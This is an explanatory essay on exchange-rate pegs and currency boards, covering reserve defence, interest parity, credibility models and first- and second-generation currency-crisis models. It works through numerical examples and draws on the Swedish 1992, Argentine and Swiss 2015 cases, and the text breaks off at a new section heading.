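# Currency pegs and currency boards as commitments that collapse

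## What an exchange-rate peg promises and how it is defended

An exchange rate is the price of one currency in another. Most large economies let that price float, so buyers and sellers in the currency market set it from minute to minute. A government that pegs its currency sets the price itself and promises to keep it there. If the government keeps its promise, anyone who holds the currency or signs a contract in it can count on it buying the same number of dollars or euros next year as it does today.

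Some pegs fix one exact price. Others set a central rate and let the market move the price freely within a band around it. Denmark has pegged its krone since 1982, first to the German mark and since 1999 to the euro. The krone may officially move 2.25% to either side of its central rate, but in practice it moves much less, according to Denmark's central bank (Danmarks Nationalbank, 2016).

### Selling reserves and raising interest rates

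Since a government cannot order the rest of the world to pay a given price for its money, it defends a peg by trading at that price itself and by making the currency more attractive to hold.

Suppose the krone is at the bottom of its band and more people want to sell kroner than to buy them. To keep the price from falling out of the band, the central bank buys the excess kroner with its reserves, the foreign-currency assets it keeps for this purpose. Economists call such trading intervention. The central bank can keep buying only until its reserves run out. Upward pressure is easier to resist, because a central bank can print as much of its own currency as buyers want, at some risk of inflation.

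Even a large stock of reserves may be small compared with the money that could leave the country. In *The Danish Problem*, Eichengreen (2023) examined why Denmark's peg has lasted when so many others have not. He put Danish reserves at about €65 billion, with a further €24 billion available through an arrangement with the European Central Bank. Denmark's short-term foreign debt was about €235 billion.

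The other defence is the interest rate. A higher rate rewards people for holding the currency and makes it more expensive for speculators to borrow and sell it. Often the prospect of a rise is enough. In Danish data for 2002 to 2016, which Eichengreen cites, the central bank was three times as likely to change its interest rate relative to the euro area's if it had intervened in the previous five days, but a rate increase followed intervention only about 15% of the time. He interprets this to mean that traders took the intervention as a warning and bought kroner before the bank had to raise rates.

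A threat that people doubt is another matter, and the arithmetic is brutal. If money can cross borders freely, a deposit in the home currency has to pay about as much as a foreign deposit plus whatever loss investors expect on the home currency. This condition is interest parity:

home interest rate ≈ foreign interest rate + expected devaluation

A devaluation is an official cut in the pegged rate. Suppose a currency is pegged at one to the dollar, and everyone is certain that a dollar will cost 1.10 within a month. Anyone who changes 100 units into dollars today can change them back into 110 after the devaluation. To keep people from selling the currency, a one-month deposit in it must pay roughly 10% extra for the month, which compounds to about 214% a year (1.10¹² ≈ 3.14).

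The sooner investors expect a devaluation, the higher the annual interest premium they demand. In a Macmillan textbook's example, the premium is 10% if they expect a 10% devaluation in a year, and 46% at an annual rate if they expect it within three months. Even a one-in-five chance of that devaluation within the month calls for about 2% extra that month, or 27% a year.

In September 1992, as traders bet that Sweden would give up its peg to the mark, the Swedish overnight interest rate rose to 75% a year, and later that month to 500%. Even 500% a year is about 1.4% a day, so it compensated investors only if they expected the krona to fall by no more than that overnight.

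The high interest rates used to defend a peg also affect the rest of the economy. Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, argued that they can do enough harm to make a government devalue, by raising its own interest bill or by hurting banks, company balance sheets and mortgage borrowers. The defence therefore does more harm as people lose faith in it and rates have to rise further.

### What a country gives up

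Interest parity also explains why every country with a peg faces a conflict between holding its exchange rate and setting interest rates to suit its own economy. When investors fully trust a peg, they expect no devaluation, so the home interest rate has to match the foreign one. Say the foreign rate is 5% and the central bank, worried about unemployment, cuts its own to 3%. Investors can now earn two points more abroad with no currency risk, so they sell the home currency. The central bank must use its reserves to buy that currency, and the reserves shrink until it either raises the rate again or abandons the peg. *A Currency Board as an Alternative to a Central Bank*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, concluded that a central bank can pursue both goals only in the very short run.

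A country can have any two of free capital movement, a fixed exchange rate and an interest rate of its own choosing, but not all three. Economists call this the trilemma. Countries that float keep their own interest rate and give up the fixed exchange rate. Others have kept both by restricting the movement of money across their borders. Denmark gave up control of its interest rate. Danmarks Nationalbank (2014) states that monetary policy serves only to keep the krone stable against the euro and does not take the state of the Danish economy into account. During the global financial crisis and the euro crisis, Danish unemployment rose from low levels to 8%, among the largest increases in the rich world, and the central bank could not cut rates independently in response.

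### Softer and harder pegs

Pegs differ in how hard they make it for a government to change the exchange rate. The softest kind is the adjustable peg. The central bank defends a rate as a matter of policy, holds whatever mix of assets it likes, and can announce a new rate when the old one becomes awkward. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) describes pegs as weaker when central banks need not back their money with foreign assets and everybody accepts devaluation as part of the arrangement.

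A currency board is a stronger commitment than an ordinary peg. The law allows the authorities to issue the monetary base (cash plus the balances that banks hold at the central bank) only against foreign reserves. The law usually also sets the exchange rate, so a devaluation requires new legislation, which would be debated in public while people were moving their money out. Adopting another country's currency outright, as Ecuador and Panama have done with the dollar, is a stronger commitment still. The country then has no national currency to devalue, and a government that wants to leave the arrangement must first create one. The country also loses the profit from issuing money, since the interest on the assets behind the notes goes to the foreign issuer. A currency board keeps most of that income, which is one reason small British colonies preferred boards to using the pound itself.

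The International Monetary Fund classifies countries by exchange-rate arrangement. Its list for April 2023 has 40 conventional pegs, 12 economies with currency boards and 14 countries with no currency of their own, as reproduced in Deutsche Bundesbank's *Global exchange rate arrangements and monetary policy framework* (2026).

Bulgaria has since moved from the middle group to the hardest arrangement. Its inflation was above 1,000% in 1997. According to *Bulgaria in the Eurozone* (2025), by the news agency BTA, a new central bank law introduced a currency board on 1 July of that year at 1,000 leva to the German mark. The euro later replaced the mark and the government removed three zeros from the lev, but the underlying exchange rate never changed. Bulgaria adopted the euro at that rate on 1 January 2026. Falagiarda, Gartner and Osterloh (2025), in *Bulgaria adopts the euro*, credit the board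 with some of the country's budgetary caution, since loose spending would have cast doubt on the peg. Public debt was 23.8% of national income in 2024, the second lowest in the European Union.

Even a currency board can be abandoned. In December 1998, the IMF economists Enoch and Gulde wrote in *Are Currency Boards a Cure for All Monetary Problems?* that no crisis had yet forced a country to give one up. Argentina, which had written its board into law in 1991, gave it up about three years after the paper appeared.

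### A currency board in small numbers

Suppose a currency board issues a currency that trades one for one with the dollar. The board holds 100 dollars of reserves and has issued a monetary base of 100, of which the public holds 60 as cash and the banks hold 40. The banks have taken deposits of 400 and lent most of them out. They like to hold 10 units of base money for every 100 of deposits, and the public likes to hold 15 in cash for every 100 it has in the bank.

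Now depositors decide to move 10 units abroad. They withdraw the money from their banks and take it to the board, which hands over 10 dollars and retires the notes.

| | Before | Just after 10 units leave | Once banks have adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's foreign reserves | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Cash held by the public | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Base money held by banks | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Monetary base | 100 | 90 | 90 |
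| Bank deposits | 400 | 390 | 360 |
| Money supply (public's cash plus deposits) | 460 | 450 | 414 |

In the middle column, the banks are short of reserves, with 30 units against 390 of deposits. They call in loans and bid for funds, which raises interest rates. If no money came back, an outflow of only 10 would shrink the money supply by 46, or a tenth. But higher rates give investors a reason to return, and falling prices help exporters, so the outflow tends to correct itself. Humpage and McIntire (1995), in *An Introduction to Currency Boards*, stress that this adjustment is automatic, requiring no official decision, but that it may take time and hurt, especially where wages and prices are slow to fall.

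A central bank with an ordinary peg can keep a loss of reserves from shrinking the monetary base. Suppose it backs a base of 100 with 40 in reserves and 60 in government bonds. If it loses 10 in reserves, it can restore the base to 100 by buying 10 in bonds from the banks. This is called sterilisation. Interest rates stay where they were, but investors still have the same reason to move their money out, and after three more rounds the reserves are gone. Humpage and McIntire grant that sterilisation spares a country needless pain when an outflow is temporary. When the cause persists, speculators see the reserves falling, judge a devaluation more likely and sell the currency faster.

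The currency board cannot run out of dollars in this way, since it has one for every unit of base money. It is vulnerable because people also think of the 400 in their bank deposits as money, and the board has only 100 dollars. In a bank run, a strict board cannot print money to lend to the banks, as a central bank can. Enoch and Gulde note that most boards keep some room to rescue banks by holding more reserves than the rule requires, but a board with 110 dollars could lend just 10 before breaking its own rule.

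### Why governments tie their own hands

The usual justification for giving up so much comes from a problem that Kydland and Prescott (1977) set out in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In their example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain and says it will not pay for levees. People know that the government will protect the houses anyway once they are up, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. The announcement fails even though it was sincere, because the government's best choice changes once the houses are there.

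Workers and firms agree wages for the coming year based on the prices they expect. If inflation then turns out higher than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more, and unemployment falls for a while. So a government that has promised stable prices has a reason to break its promise. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages in advance. Kydland and Prescott showed that the country then ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment than it would have with stable prices.

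Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, gave the temptation a simple form. In each period the government bears a cost

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b measure how much inflation hurts and how much a surprise helps. With a = 1 and b = 10, a government that takes expectations as given always does best by choosing 10% inflation. The possible outcomes are these:

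| People expect | Government delivers | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −50 (a gain) |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 50 |
| 10% | 0% | 100 |

Without a binding promise, the country ends up in the third row. With one, it reaches the second row, which is better, though the government is still tempted by the first. The fourth row follows from the same formula and matters a good deal for pegs, because it shows that the worst outcome for a government comes from keeping a promise that nobody believed.

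A government may keep its promise of low inflation to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon suppose that people who have been cheated expect 10% inflation for one period and then trust the government again. Cheating brings a gain of 50 now and a loss of 50 next period. If the government values next period's losses at nine-tenths of today's, that loss counts as only 45, so it would break a promise of zero inflation. It would keep a promise of about half a percent, but not a lower one. The exact figure means little, because longer punishments would support stricter promises, but reputation always restrains an impatient government less than a patient one.

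A peg can strengthen the promise of low inflation. Inflation figures arrive late and people can dispute their causes, whereas anyone can check an exchange rate immediately. The peg also ties the country to a central bank with a better record. If Bulgaria printed money faster than Germany did, its reserves would drain. Zanetti and Soffritti (2008) describe this as importing credibility from abroad in exchange for less independence in monetary policy. There is some evidence that this works. Enoch and Gulde report a study of IMF member countries over more than 25 years, which found annual inflation about 3.5 percentage points lower under currency boards, even compared with other pegs. But a government ready to accept a currency board may have been ready to stop printing money anyway.

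A government that would gain from surprise inflation would also gain from a surprise devaluation, so promising a fixed exchange rate instead of stable prices does not remove the temptation to break the promise. A peg helps only if breaking it brings legal or political consequences, or damage at home, beyond those of breaking a promise about prices. Keeping the peg also becomes harder in a recession, when the country wants lower interest rates, and harder still when investors notice the strain.

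Critics of currency boards, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, say that even a fully backed peg depends on whether the government will accept falling prices and a recession to keep it. Argentina and Hong Kong both had currency boards, and speculators doubted that either government would do so. They were right about Argentina but wrong about Hong Kong.

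## Unable to keep the peg or unwilling to

A peg can end because the central bank has no reserves left to sell, or because the government decides that keeping the peg would do more harm than breaking it. The two endings look much alike from outside, since in both reserves fall while ministers deny that anything will change. But larger reserves, which help a government that is running out of them, do little if the government wants to abandon the peg.

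### How a peg runs out of reserves

Economists modelled the exhaustion of reserves first, taking the idea from commodity markets. In the 1970s Stephen Salant, then at the Federal Reserve, asked what would happen if an official agency promised to sell a commodity at a fixed price out of a limited stock. Speculators would leave the stock alone while the official price was above the price that would prevail in a free market, and buy all of it once the free-market price rose above the official one. *Currency Crises* (Krugman, Rogoff and colleagues, 1999) recounts that Salant pointed to the late 1960s, when a wave of speculative buying in effect closed the open market in gold.

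In Krugman (1979), *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, a government keeps printing money to cover its budget deficit while the central bank keeps selling reserves to hold the exchange rate. Reserves decline gradually until a speculative attack takes the rest, well before the gradual decline would have used them up. People rush to sell the currency because they expect the government to abandon its peg. Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a simpler version of this model in 1984, which Krugman (1999), in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, called "much cleaner" than his own. Economists now call both of them first-generation models.

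Suppose a central bank has issued 100 units of money, backed by 50 in dollar reserves and 50 in government bonds, and has pegged the price of a dollar at 1. Each year the government spends 5 more than it collects and covers the gap by selling bonds to the central bank, which pays with new money. But the public wants to hold only 100 units, so people exchange the extra 5 for dollars at the central bank. The money supply stays at 100, while reserves fall by 5 a year and, at that rate, would run out after ten years.

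Once the peg ends, the central bank no longer buys back the new money with foreign reserves, so the money stays in circulation and prices rise. Because money is now losing value, people cut their holdings from 100 units to 80, measured at the old prices.

The timing of the attack depends on the shadow exchange rate, which is what a dollar would cost if the peg ended today and speculators had bought all the reserves. The only money left would be what the bank had issued against bonds, and people would want to hold 80 units of it at the old prices. The price of a dollar would therefore be the value of the bonds divided by 80.

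| Year | Reserves | Bonds at the central bank | Price of a dollar if the peg ended now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 20 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 10 | 90 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 1.25 |

An attack in year 4 would lose money, because speculators would pay 1 each for dollars that would be worth only 0.88 afterwards. A general loss of confidence would not break the peg either, because people would want to get rid of 20 units of money and the bank would have 30 in reserves.

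Suppose instead that everybody waited until the reserves ran out in year 10. The dollar would jump from 1 to 1.25 overnight, and anyone who had bought dollars the day before would gain 25%. So people would buy the day before, which would bring the jump forward by a day, and then buying a day earlier would be profitable. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day back to year 6, when reserves are 20 and the shadow rate is exactly 1. On that day people hand in 20 units of money for the last 20 in reserves. The money supply falls to 80, which is all that people now want to hold, and the exchange rate does not jump.

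The reserves lost on the day of the attack would have covered another four years of deficits. A finance minister could have truthfully called the reserves ample the evening before, judging by the deficits alone. Krugman and colleagues conclude from this that a country can lose billions in a few days without any panic or plot, because each speculator is only trying not to be the last one holding the currency.

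The date of the attack depends on how strongly people react to the prospect of inflation. If money demand would drop to 60 instead of 80, the attack comes when reserves are 40, in year 2. If it would not drop at all, nobody has a reason to rush and the reserves last the full ten years. Every extra 5 units of reserves delays the collapse by a year but does not prevent it unless the government also closes its deficit.

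Real investors do not know when a peg will collapse. Flood and Garber also studied a case in which the central bank's lending to the government grows unevenly, so that one bad month could exhaust the reserves without warning. Obstfeld notes that this version is more realistic in two respects. Interest rates rise as the reserves shrink, because a collapse is becoming more likely, and the currency falls sharply on the day the peg ends.

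### Why reserves are seldom the real limit

Obstfeld's 1994 critique rests largely on the fact that a government can borrow reserves, whereas the world's supply of gold is limited.

In the example, the central bank holds 80 in government bonds when the attack comes in year 6. If it sold 20 of them to the public, it would take in the 20 units of money that people no longer wanted, and they would not need to exchange that money for reserves. It could also borrow dollars abroad. Either way, somebody has to pay interest on the new debt, and the yearly deficit remains. But a central bank whose only trouble is a shortage of reserves can usually get more. Obstfeld therefore traces such shortages to the budget, because a government with sound finances could borrow enough to buy back a large part of the monetary base and defeat any attack.

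Obstfeld and Rogoff (1995) argue in *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* that the monetary authorities of industrial countries "easily have the resources" to beat virtually any private attack on a peg. If markets doubt that the authorities will use those resources, however, the defence can do great damage to the rest of the economy.

Obstfeld's main example is Sweden in 1992. The Swedish central bank's reserves were not draining in the first half of the year, and they had fallen only slightly by early August. When speculators attacked the krona in September, the bank borrowed reserves and raised its overnight rate to 500%. The attack failed, money came back, and interest rates fell. When speculators returned in November, the bank raised rates only a little and spent its reserves instead, selling more than 160 billion kronor's worth of foreign currency in six days before it let the krona float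 on 19 November. Excluding what the government had borrowed for the defence, Sweden's reserves were arguably below zero by the end of the month.

Obstfeld calls Sweden's reserve losses in November "a symptom, and not the cause", though the figures alone would suggest that the country had run out of reserves. The authorities could have returned to very high interest rates, which had worked two months earlier, but chose not to. Unemployment had risen to 5.3%, from an average of 2.4% over the previous ten years. The budget had swung from surplus to a deficit of 7.1% of national income, and the banks were too weak to withstand another spell of very high rates.

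The same question applies to the country in the worked example, whose government could have raised taxes in year 1. First-generation models leave out that choice and treat the deficit as given. Obstfeld describes several attempts to model the politics behind it. In one, rival groups each hold out for the other to bear the cost of balancing the budget, and the reserves run down while they wait. In another, each ministry spends from the shared budget without regard to the total. In both cases the country is unable to defend its peg by the end, but only because nobody was willing to pay for it earlier.

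The older models are still useful because some governments have no one left to borrow from, and for them the arithmetic of year 6 holds. Krugman and colleagues also defend the model as a metaphor for any policy that a fixed rate cannot survive. But the model fits western Europe in 1992 badly, because the countries under attack could still borrow freely, had low inflation and did not need to print money to cover their deficits.

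### What full backing leaves uncovered

A currency board may not lend to the government, so the slow drain in the example cannot start. Its weak point is still bank deposits, which its reserves do not cover. Humpage and McIntire write the money supply as a multiple of the base:

money supply = base × (1 + c) / (r + c)

Here c is the cash the public holds per unit of deposits, and r is the base money banks hold per unit of deposits. The small currency board described earlier had a base of 100, c = 0.15 and r = 0.10, which gives a money supply of 460.

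Suppose rumours of a devaluation spread before anyone has moved a dollar abroad. Depositors double the cash they hold per unit of deposits (c = 0.30), and the banks, fearing a run, double the base money they hold per unit of deposits (r = 0.20). The money supply falls to 260. The board still has all 100 of its dollars, but deposits have halved from 400 to 200, and the banks have had to call in loans on the same scale.

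High interest rates can bring depositors back, but they hurt borrowers and banks, so a fully backed peg lasts only as long as the government is willing to accept that harm. Krugman and colleagues likewise argue that full backing keeps speculators from mechanically forcing a government to devalue but does not keep the government from choosing to.

Speculators attacked the Argentine peso in 1995, even though Argentina had a currency board and little trade with Mexico, which had just devalued. They presumably suspected that the government would give up the board to reduce unemployment. The capital outflow shrank the monetary base, and the country fell into a banking crisis and a severe recession. The government kept the board that time, with the help of official loans from abroad.

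### When the government would rather leave

Once the question is what a government will choose, a model needs to show what it is choosing between. Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, reduced a large family of newer models to one comparison. Economists call these second-generation models. The government has a reason to want a cheaper currency, such as unemployment or a heavy debt. It also has a reason to keep its word, usually because it has staked its reputation on the peg. If nobody expects a devaluation, it leaves when

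(a × gap)² > C

The gap is the percentage difference between the pegged rate and the rate the government would choose if it had made no promise. The number a measures how much harm each percentage point of the gap does. C is the exit cost, which is the harm the government faces from breaking the peg, such as lost reputation, lost votes, legal trouble, or damage to banks and debtors.

Set a = 1 and C = 150. The units are arbitrary, but both sides of the comparison use the same ones.

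| Gap | Cost of staying | Choice if C = 150 | Choice if C = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | stay | stay |
| 10% | 100 | stay | stay |
| 15% | 225 | leave | stay |
| 20% | 400 | leave | leave |

The exact limit is the square root of C divided by a. With C = 150, the government leaves once the gap passes about 12.2%. Because the harm from a gap grows with its square, doubling the exit cost raises the limit only to 17.3%, and doubling the limit would take four times the exit cost. Anything that doubles a, such as a wave of variable-rate mortgages, cuts the limit in half.

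These figures depend on treating harm as the square of the gap. Krugman chose the square for simplicity and says that the argument does not need any particular form. If harm rose in proportion to the gap, doubling C would double the limit. It is reasonable to think that harm grows faster than the gap, since a currency that is 2% too expensive is a nuisance and one that is 20% too expensive closes factories, but nobody has measured the curve. Even without the square, for any finite exit cost, some gap is large enough to make the government leave.

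Gaps also tend to grow. If prices in the pegging country rise 3% a year faster than those of its trading partners while the exchange rate stays fixed, its goods become more expensive abroad and the gap widens by roughly three points a year. With C = 150 the peg lasts about four years, and with C = 300 a little under six. Like the larger reserves in the earlier example, a larger exit cost postpones the end of the peg, which only a change of policy could prevent. Krugman lists other slow pressures in the same direction: families use up their savings during long unemployment, interest compounds on the public debt, and a government loses its majority or faces an election. Once investors expect a devaluation, the peg costs more to keep and the limit falls below 12.2%.

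The exit cost can also change, sometimes for reasons outside the country. Sweden had pegged its currency partly to prove that it was fit to join the European Community. In June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which was to lead to a common currency, and what Sweden stood to gain began to look less certain. In September Britain and Italy left the European system of pegged rates, which made devaluing less damaging to the Swedish government's reputation. In the formula, a fall in C from 150 to 75 lowers the limit from 12.2% to 8.7%, so a country can cross it even if its own economy hasn't changed.

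In Krugman's model, the penalty for devaluing, C, is the same whether the devaluation is large or small, so a government that has decided to devalue may as well go all the way to the rate it prefers. In December 1994, Mexico devalued by 15%, which investors widely thought was too little. According to Krugman and colleagues, the government had given up its credibility without persuading anyone that the devaluation was over. The peso soon fell to half its former value.

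### Two ways the pressure builds

Krugman's formula takes the harm from keeping the peg as given. Obstfeld's 1994 paper explains where that harm comes from, using two models in which a government weighs it against the harm from abandoning the peg.

The public debt drives the first of them. A government that owes money in its own currency can repay it out of taxes, or it can devalue, which raises prices and so reduces the debt's real value. Both hurt, and the government picks the mix that hurts least. The more it owes, the more it wants to devalue. A rise in interest rates therefore makes devaluation more attractive, because the government owes more when it refinances its old debt at a higher rate.

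A rise in interest rates does more damage when more of a government's debt falls due soon. Suppose two governments each owe a year's national income, but one must refinance all of it this year and the other only a tenth. If rates rise by ten percentage points, the first has to find an extra 10% of national income and the second an extra 1%. Obstfeld concludes that a government can protect its peg by matching its near-term payments with the money it expects to receive.

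Borrowing in foreign currency also protects a peg, since a devaluation doesn't shrink a debt in marks or dollars. But Obstfeld warns that a little foreign borrowing can make things worse. It leaves less domestic debt for a devaluation to erode, so a government that still wants relief has to devalue by more.

He thought the model captured part of Italy's crisis in September 1992. Much of the government's debt had floating interest rates, so the government was in effect refinancing it continually, and when rates jumped it had to rely heavily on the Bank of Italy for cash. Krugman and colleagues give the older example of the French franc in the 1920s, which speculators attacked mainly because they suspected that France would inflate away its debts from the First World War.

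Obstfeld's other model concerns unemployment and builds on the wage-setting problem that Kydland and Prescott, and then Barro and Gordon, described. When a shock such as a fall in foreign demand cuts output, wages cannot adjust in time, but a devaluation can restore some of the lost jobs, just as surprise inflation would. In Obstfeld's numerical example, a government not committed to a peg would use the exchange rate to offset about 87% of any shortfall in output. If output were 5% below target, the government would devalue by a little over 4%. This devaluation is the gap in Krugman's formula.

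If changing the rate carries a fixed cost, the government ignores ordinary slumps and devalues only in bad ones. This can be useful because the peg then contains an escape clause, an understood condition under which the government may suspend its promise. The country gets discipline in normal times and relief in severe slumps. Obstfeld doubts that the arrangement is easy to run, because the point at which the government devalues depends on what workers and investors expect it to do. Krugman and colleagues see a desire to reduce unemployment behind Britain's departure from the gold standard in 1931 and sterling's exit from its European peg in 1992.

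Jeanne (1999), in *Currency Crises*, compared the two generations of models and argued that both are useful. The older models help explain how an attack unfolds, but to explain why the crises of the 1990s happened, he argued, economists also need to look at unemployment, the state of the banks and policymakers' reputations. The drawback is that almost any collapse can be made to fit this wider list of causes afterwards. A cleaner test would be a case where a peg broke even though the central bank could not have run out of what it needed to defend the peg.

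### The Swiss ceiling on the franc

In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank abandoned its ceiling on the value of the franc. During the euro crisis, investors looking for safety had bought so many francs that the currency's rise threatened Swiss exporters and pushed prices down. On 6 September 2011 the bank announced that it would no longer let a euro cost less than 1.20 francs, and that it would buy unlimited quantities of foreign currency to enforce that limit.

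The bank was defending its currency against buyers instead of sellers. It paid for euros with francs it created itself, so its reserves grew as the pressure rose, and it faced no equivalent of year 6 in the earlier example.

On 15 January 2015 the bank dropped the ceiling without notice. Within minutes the euro fell from 1.20 francs to about 0.85, before recovering to around 1. Swiss shares lost about 9% that day. Three days earlier the bank's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, had described the ceiling as the cornerstone of its monetary policy.

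The bank's announcement said that the economy no longer needed the ceiling's protection because the franc was less overvalued than in 2011. The euro had fallen a long way against the dollar and had taken the franc down with it. The chairman, Thomas Jordan, also argued that the policy could not last. Investors expected the European Central Bank to begin buying government bonds on a large scale, a program it announced a week later, and they were selling more and more euros for francs. Jordan later said that holding the ceiling through January alone would have required buying about 100 billion francs' worth of foreign currency.

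A central bank can normally discourage such buyers by cutting interest rates, but Swiss rates were already about zero. If investors see a one-in-twenty chance each month that the ceiling will go and the franc will jump by 20%, they expect to gain 1% a month from holding francs. Cancelling that gain would take an interest rate of roughly minus 12% a year. *Currency Boards when Interest Rates are Zero* describes the same difficulty for a currency board: with rates stuck at zero, inflows can no longer push them down, and reserves may grow without limit for as long as people think the currency might rise.

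The growing reserves also exposed the Swiss National Bank to large losses if the franc rose. By the end of 2014 it held roughly 500 billion francs in foreign currency, about three-quarters of Switzerland's annual national income, so a 10% rise in the franc would mean a loss of about 50 billion. The bank lost about that much in the first half of 2015 and ended the year with a loss of about 23 billion. Consumer prices fell by 1.1% in 2015 and growth slowed, though the country avoided a recession.

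None of this could have bankrupted the bank, because it owes its debts in francs, which it can create. The losses mattered politically because the Swiss cantons receive most of the profit that the bank distributes. They complained loudly when it paid them nothing for 2013, after a fall in the price of gold. The bank could have continued but judged that it should not, so this is a clear case of unwillingness.

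The Swiss case also shows a gap in Krugman's formula, which treats the exit cost as fixed. In Switzerland, each month of defending the ceiling added to the central bank's euro holdings, and so to the loss it would take if it ever stopped. A bank certain of holding the ceiling for good could ignore this, but one that expected to leave eventually had a reason to leave soon. It also had a reason to give no warning, since a hint would have led speculators across Europe to buy francs at the old price.

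After the Swiss central bank gave up its ceiling on the franc, investors bet that the Danish krone's peg to the euro would also break upwards. Danmarks Nationalbank cut its deposit rate four times in less than three weeks, to minus 0.75%, and bought foreign currency worth about 275 billion kroner in January and February. The government temporarily stopped issuing bonds to give foreign investors less to buy. By March the pressure had faded and the peg was intact. Both central banks could create unlimited amounts of their own currency, but Denmark had organised its monetary policy around a peg since 1982, whereas the Swiss bank called its ceiling an exceptional and temporary measure on the day it gave it up.

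## Whether expectations alone can break a peg

A crisis is self-fulfilling if the peg collapses because people expected it to and would otherwise have lasted. Many attacks that look self-fulfilling only hasten a collapse that would have happened later. In the earlier reserve example, the peg would have survived year 6 if speculators had not attacked, but the government's deficit would have ended it in year 10.

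Krugman points out that to show expectations alone broke a peg, one has to show that a similar attack would have succeeded months earlier, so that the peg had already depended on people's trust for some time. Showing that the peg would have survived the week without an attack is not enough, because that is also true of a doomed peg.

### One gap, two outcomes

The government in Krugman's comparison left when the harm from the gap exceeded the exit cost, on the assumption that nobody expected a devaluation. If people do expect one, interest rates rise and the peg costs more to keep. The government then leaves when

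((a + b) × gap)² > C

The new number, b, measures the harm done by each percentage point of devaluation that people expect. It multiplies the gap because a government that gives up its peg goes all the way to the rate it prefers, and investors know this. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and C = 150, the comparison looks like this:

| Gap | Cost of staying if people trust the peg | Cost of staying if they expect a devaluation | What the government does |
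|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 56 | stays |
| 8% | 64 | 144 | stays |
| 10% | 100 | 225 | whatever people expect |
| 12% | 144 | 324 | whatever people expect |
| 15% | 225 | 506 | leaves |

A peg that investors expect to fall does so once the gap passes about 8.2%, while one they trust lasts until the gap reaches 12.2%. Between those limits, either expectation fulfills itself, which economists call multiple equilibria. A sunspot is their term for an event that shifts investors from trust to fear without changing economic fundamentals.

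A government can protect itself in two ways. Doubling the exit cost to 300 raises the vulnerable range to between 11.5% and 17.3%, so a peg with a 10% gap is safe again. Halving b, for instance by borrowing for longer terms so that a jump in interest rates does less damage, raises the lower limit to 9.8% without changing the upper limit.

Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993) were among the first to suggest that self-fulfilling attacks helped to break up the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), the European system of pegged rates that speculators attacked in 1992 and 1993. Two years later, with Andrew Rose, they went further and concluded that pegs could not coexist with free capital movement, and that the only lasting alternatives to floating were a shared currency or capital controls. If they were right, good policy could not save a peg. This already looks too strong, because in the table no amount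 of fear breaks a peg with a gap of 5%.

### Krugman's reply

In a 1996 paper, Krugman accepted the formula but argued that the range between the two limits is narrower than it looks, and may vanish, once people consider how the gap is likely to change.

Suppose the gap starts at zero and widens by a quarter of a point each month, and everybody knows it will continue to do so. In month 49 it reaches 12.25%, and the government leaves even if nobody has attacked. Investors therefore know in month 48 that a devaluation is a month away, and they demand high interest rates. With the gap at 12%, those rates raise the cost of staying to (12 + 0.5 × 12.25)², or about 329, so the government leaves in month 48 instead. Investors can work this out too, so they expect a devaluation in month 47, and so on backwards.

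The chain stops at month 33, when the gap is 8.25% and the cost of staying is 156, just above the exit cost. A month earlier the cost would have been 147, and the government would have stayed however frightened people were. The attack therefore comes in month 33, the first month it can succeed and 16 months before the peg would have fallen without an attack. The same reasoning brought the attack on reserves forward from year 10 to year 6, and it leaves no range in which both outcomes are possible.

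Real governments sometimes change course, and overvalued currencies sometimes recover. Krugman therefore supposed that the gap might widen in the next period with probability p and would otherwise narrow. Even investors who trust the peg must now allow for bad luck pushing it over the edge, so they expect some devaluation. The peg has to fall when

((a + p × b) × gap)² > C

| Chance that the gap widens next | Largest gap a peg can survive |
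|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% |
| 1 in 4 | 10.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 9.8% |
| 3 in 4 | 8.9% |
| certain | 8.2% |

With even odds, both outcomes are possible only between 8.2% and 9.8%. Krugman also gives a shortcut, a weighted average of the two outer limits, which would put the upper end at 10.2% instead, but it does not follow from his own condition. Both figures eliminate at least half of the range. The government's resolve may also be uncertain, and Krugman showed that this uncertainty leads speculators to attack early to test it.

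Obstfeld and Timothy Kehoe, an economist at the University of Minnesota, replied to the paper in the same volume. Obstfeld complained that Krugman was attacking a straw man, since nobody had modelled a world in which any peg could fall at any time. He compared pegs to banks. Some banks are strong enough to withstand any run and some are certain to fail, but others have temporary bad luck and survive unless their depositors panic.

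His more damaging objection was that Krugman treats the gap as independent of expectations, when expectations help to create it. Take a peg with a gap of 7%, which is safe from attack. If unions expect a devaluation and win wages 3% higher than they otherwise would, the country's goods become more expensive and the gap grows towards 10%, where fear can break the peg. If the unions had trusted the peg, the gap would have stayed at 7%. So the gap can follow several paths, not just the one that investors are supposed to reason backwards from.

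Kehoe found that the result also depends on whose expectations cause the harm. In Krugman's formula, the harm today comes from the devaluation people expect tomorrow. In Obstfeld's unemployment model, it comes from the devaluation workers expected when they agreed today's wages. Knowing that the peg will end next year doesn't change those wages, so the backward reasoning never starts. Kehoe combined the two. If half of b comes from each source, the certainty of decline lowers the largest gap the peg can survive from 12.2% to 9.8%, but either outcome is still possible between 8.2% and 9.8%.

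Krugman's argument is therefore strongest for a peg that is visibly heading for collapse, and nobody had claimed that such pegs could last. In the discussion afterwards, he said he wrote the paper after hearing people claim that any fixed rate was open to attack, however responsible the government. His critics agreed with him that this claim was wrong. They also agreed that when the future is uncertain, some pegs fall that could have survived.

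### Small differences in what speculators know

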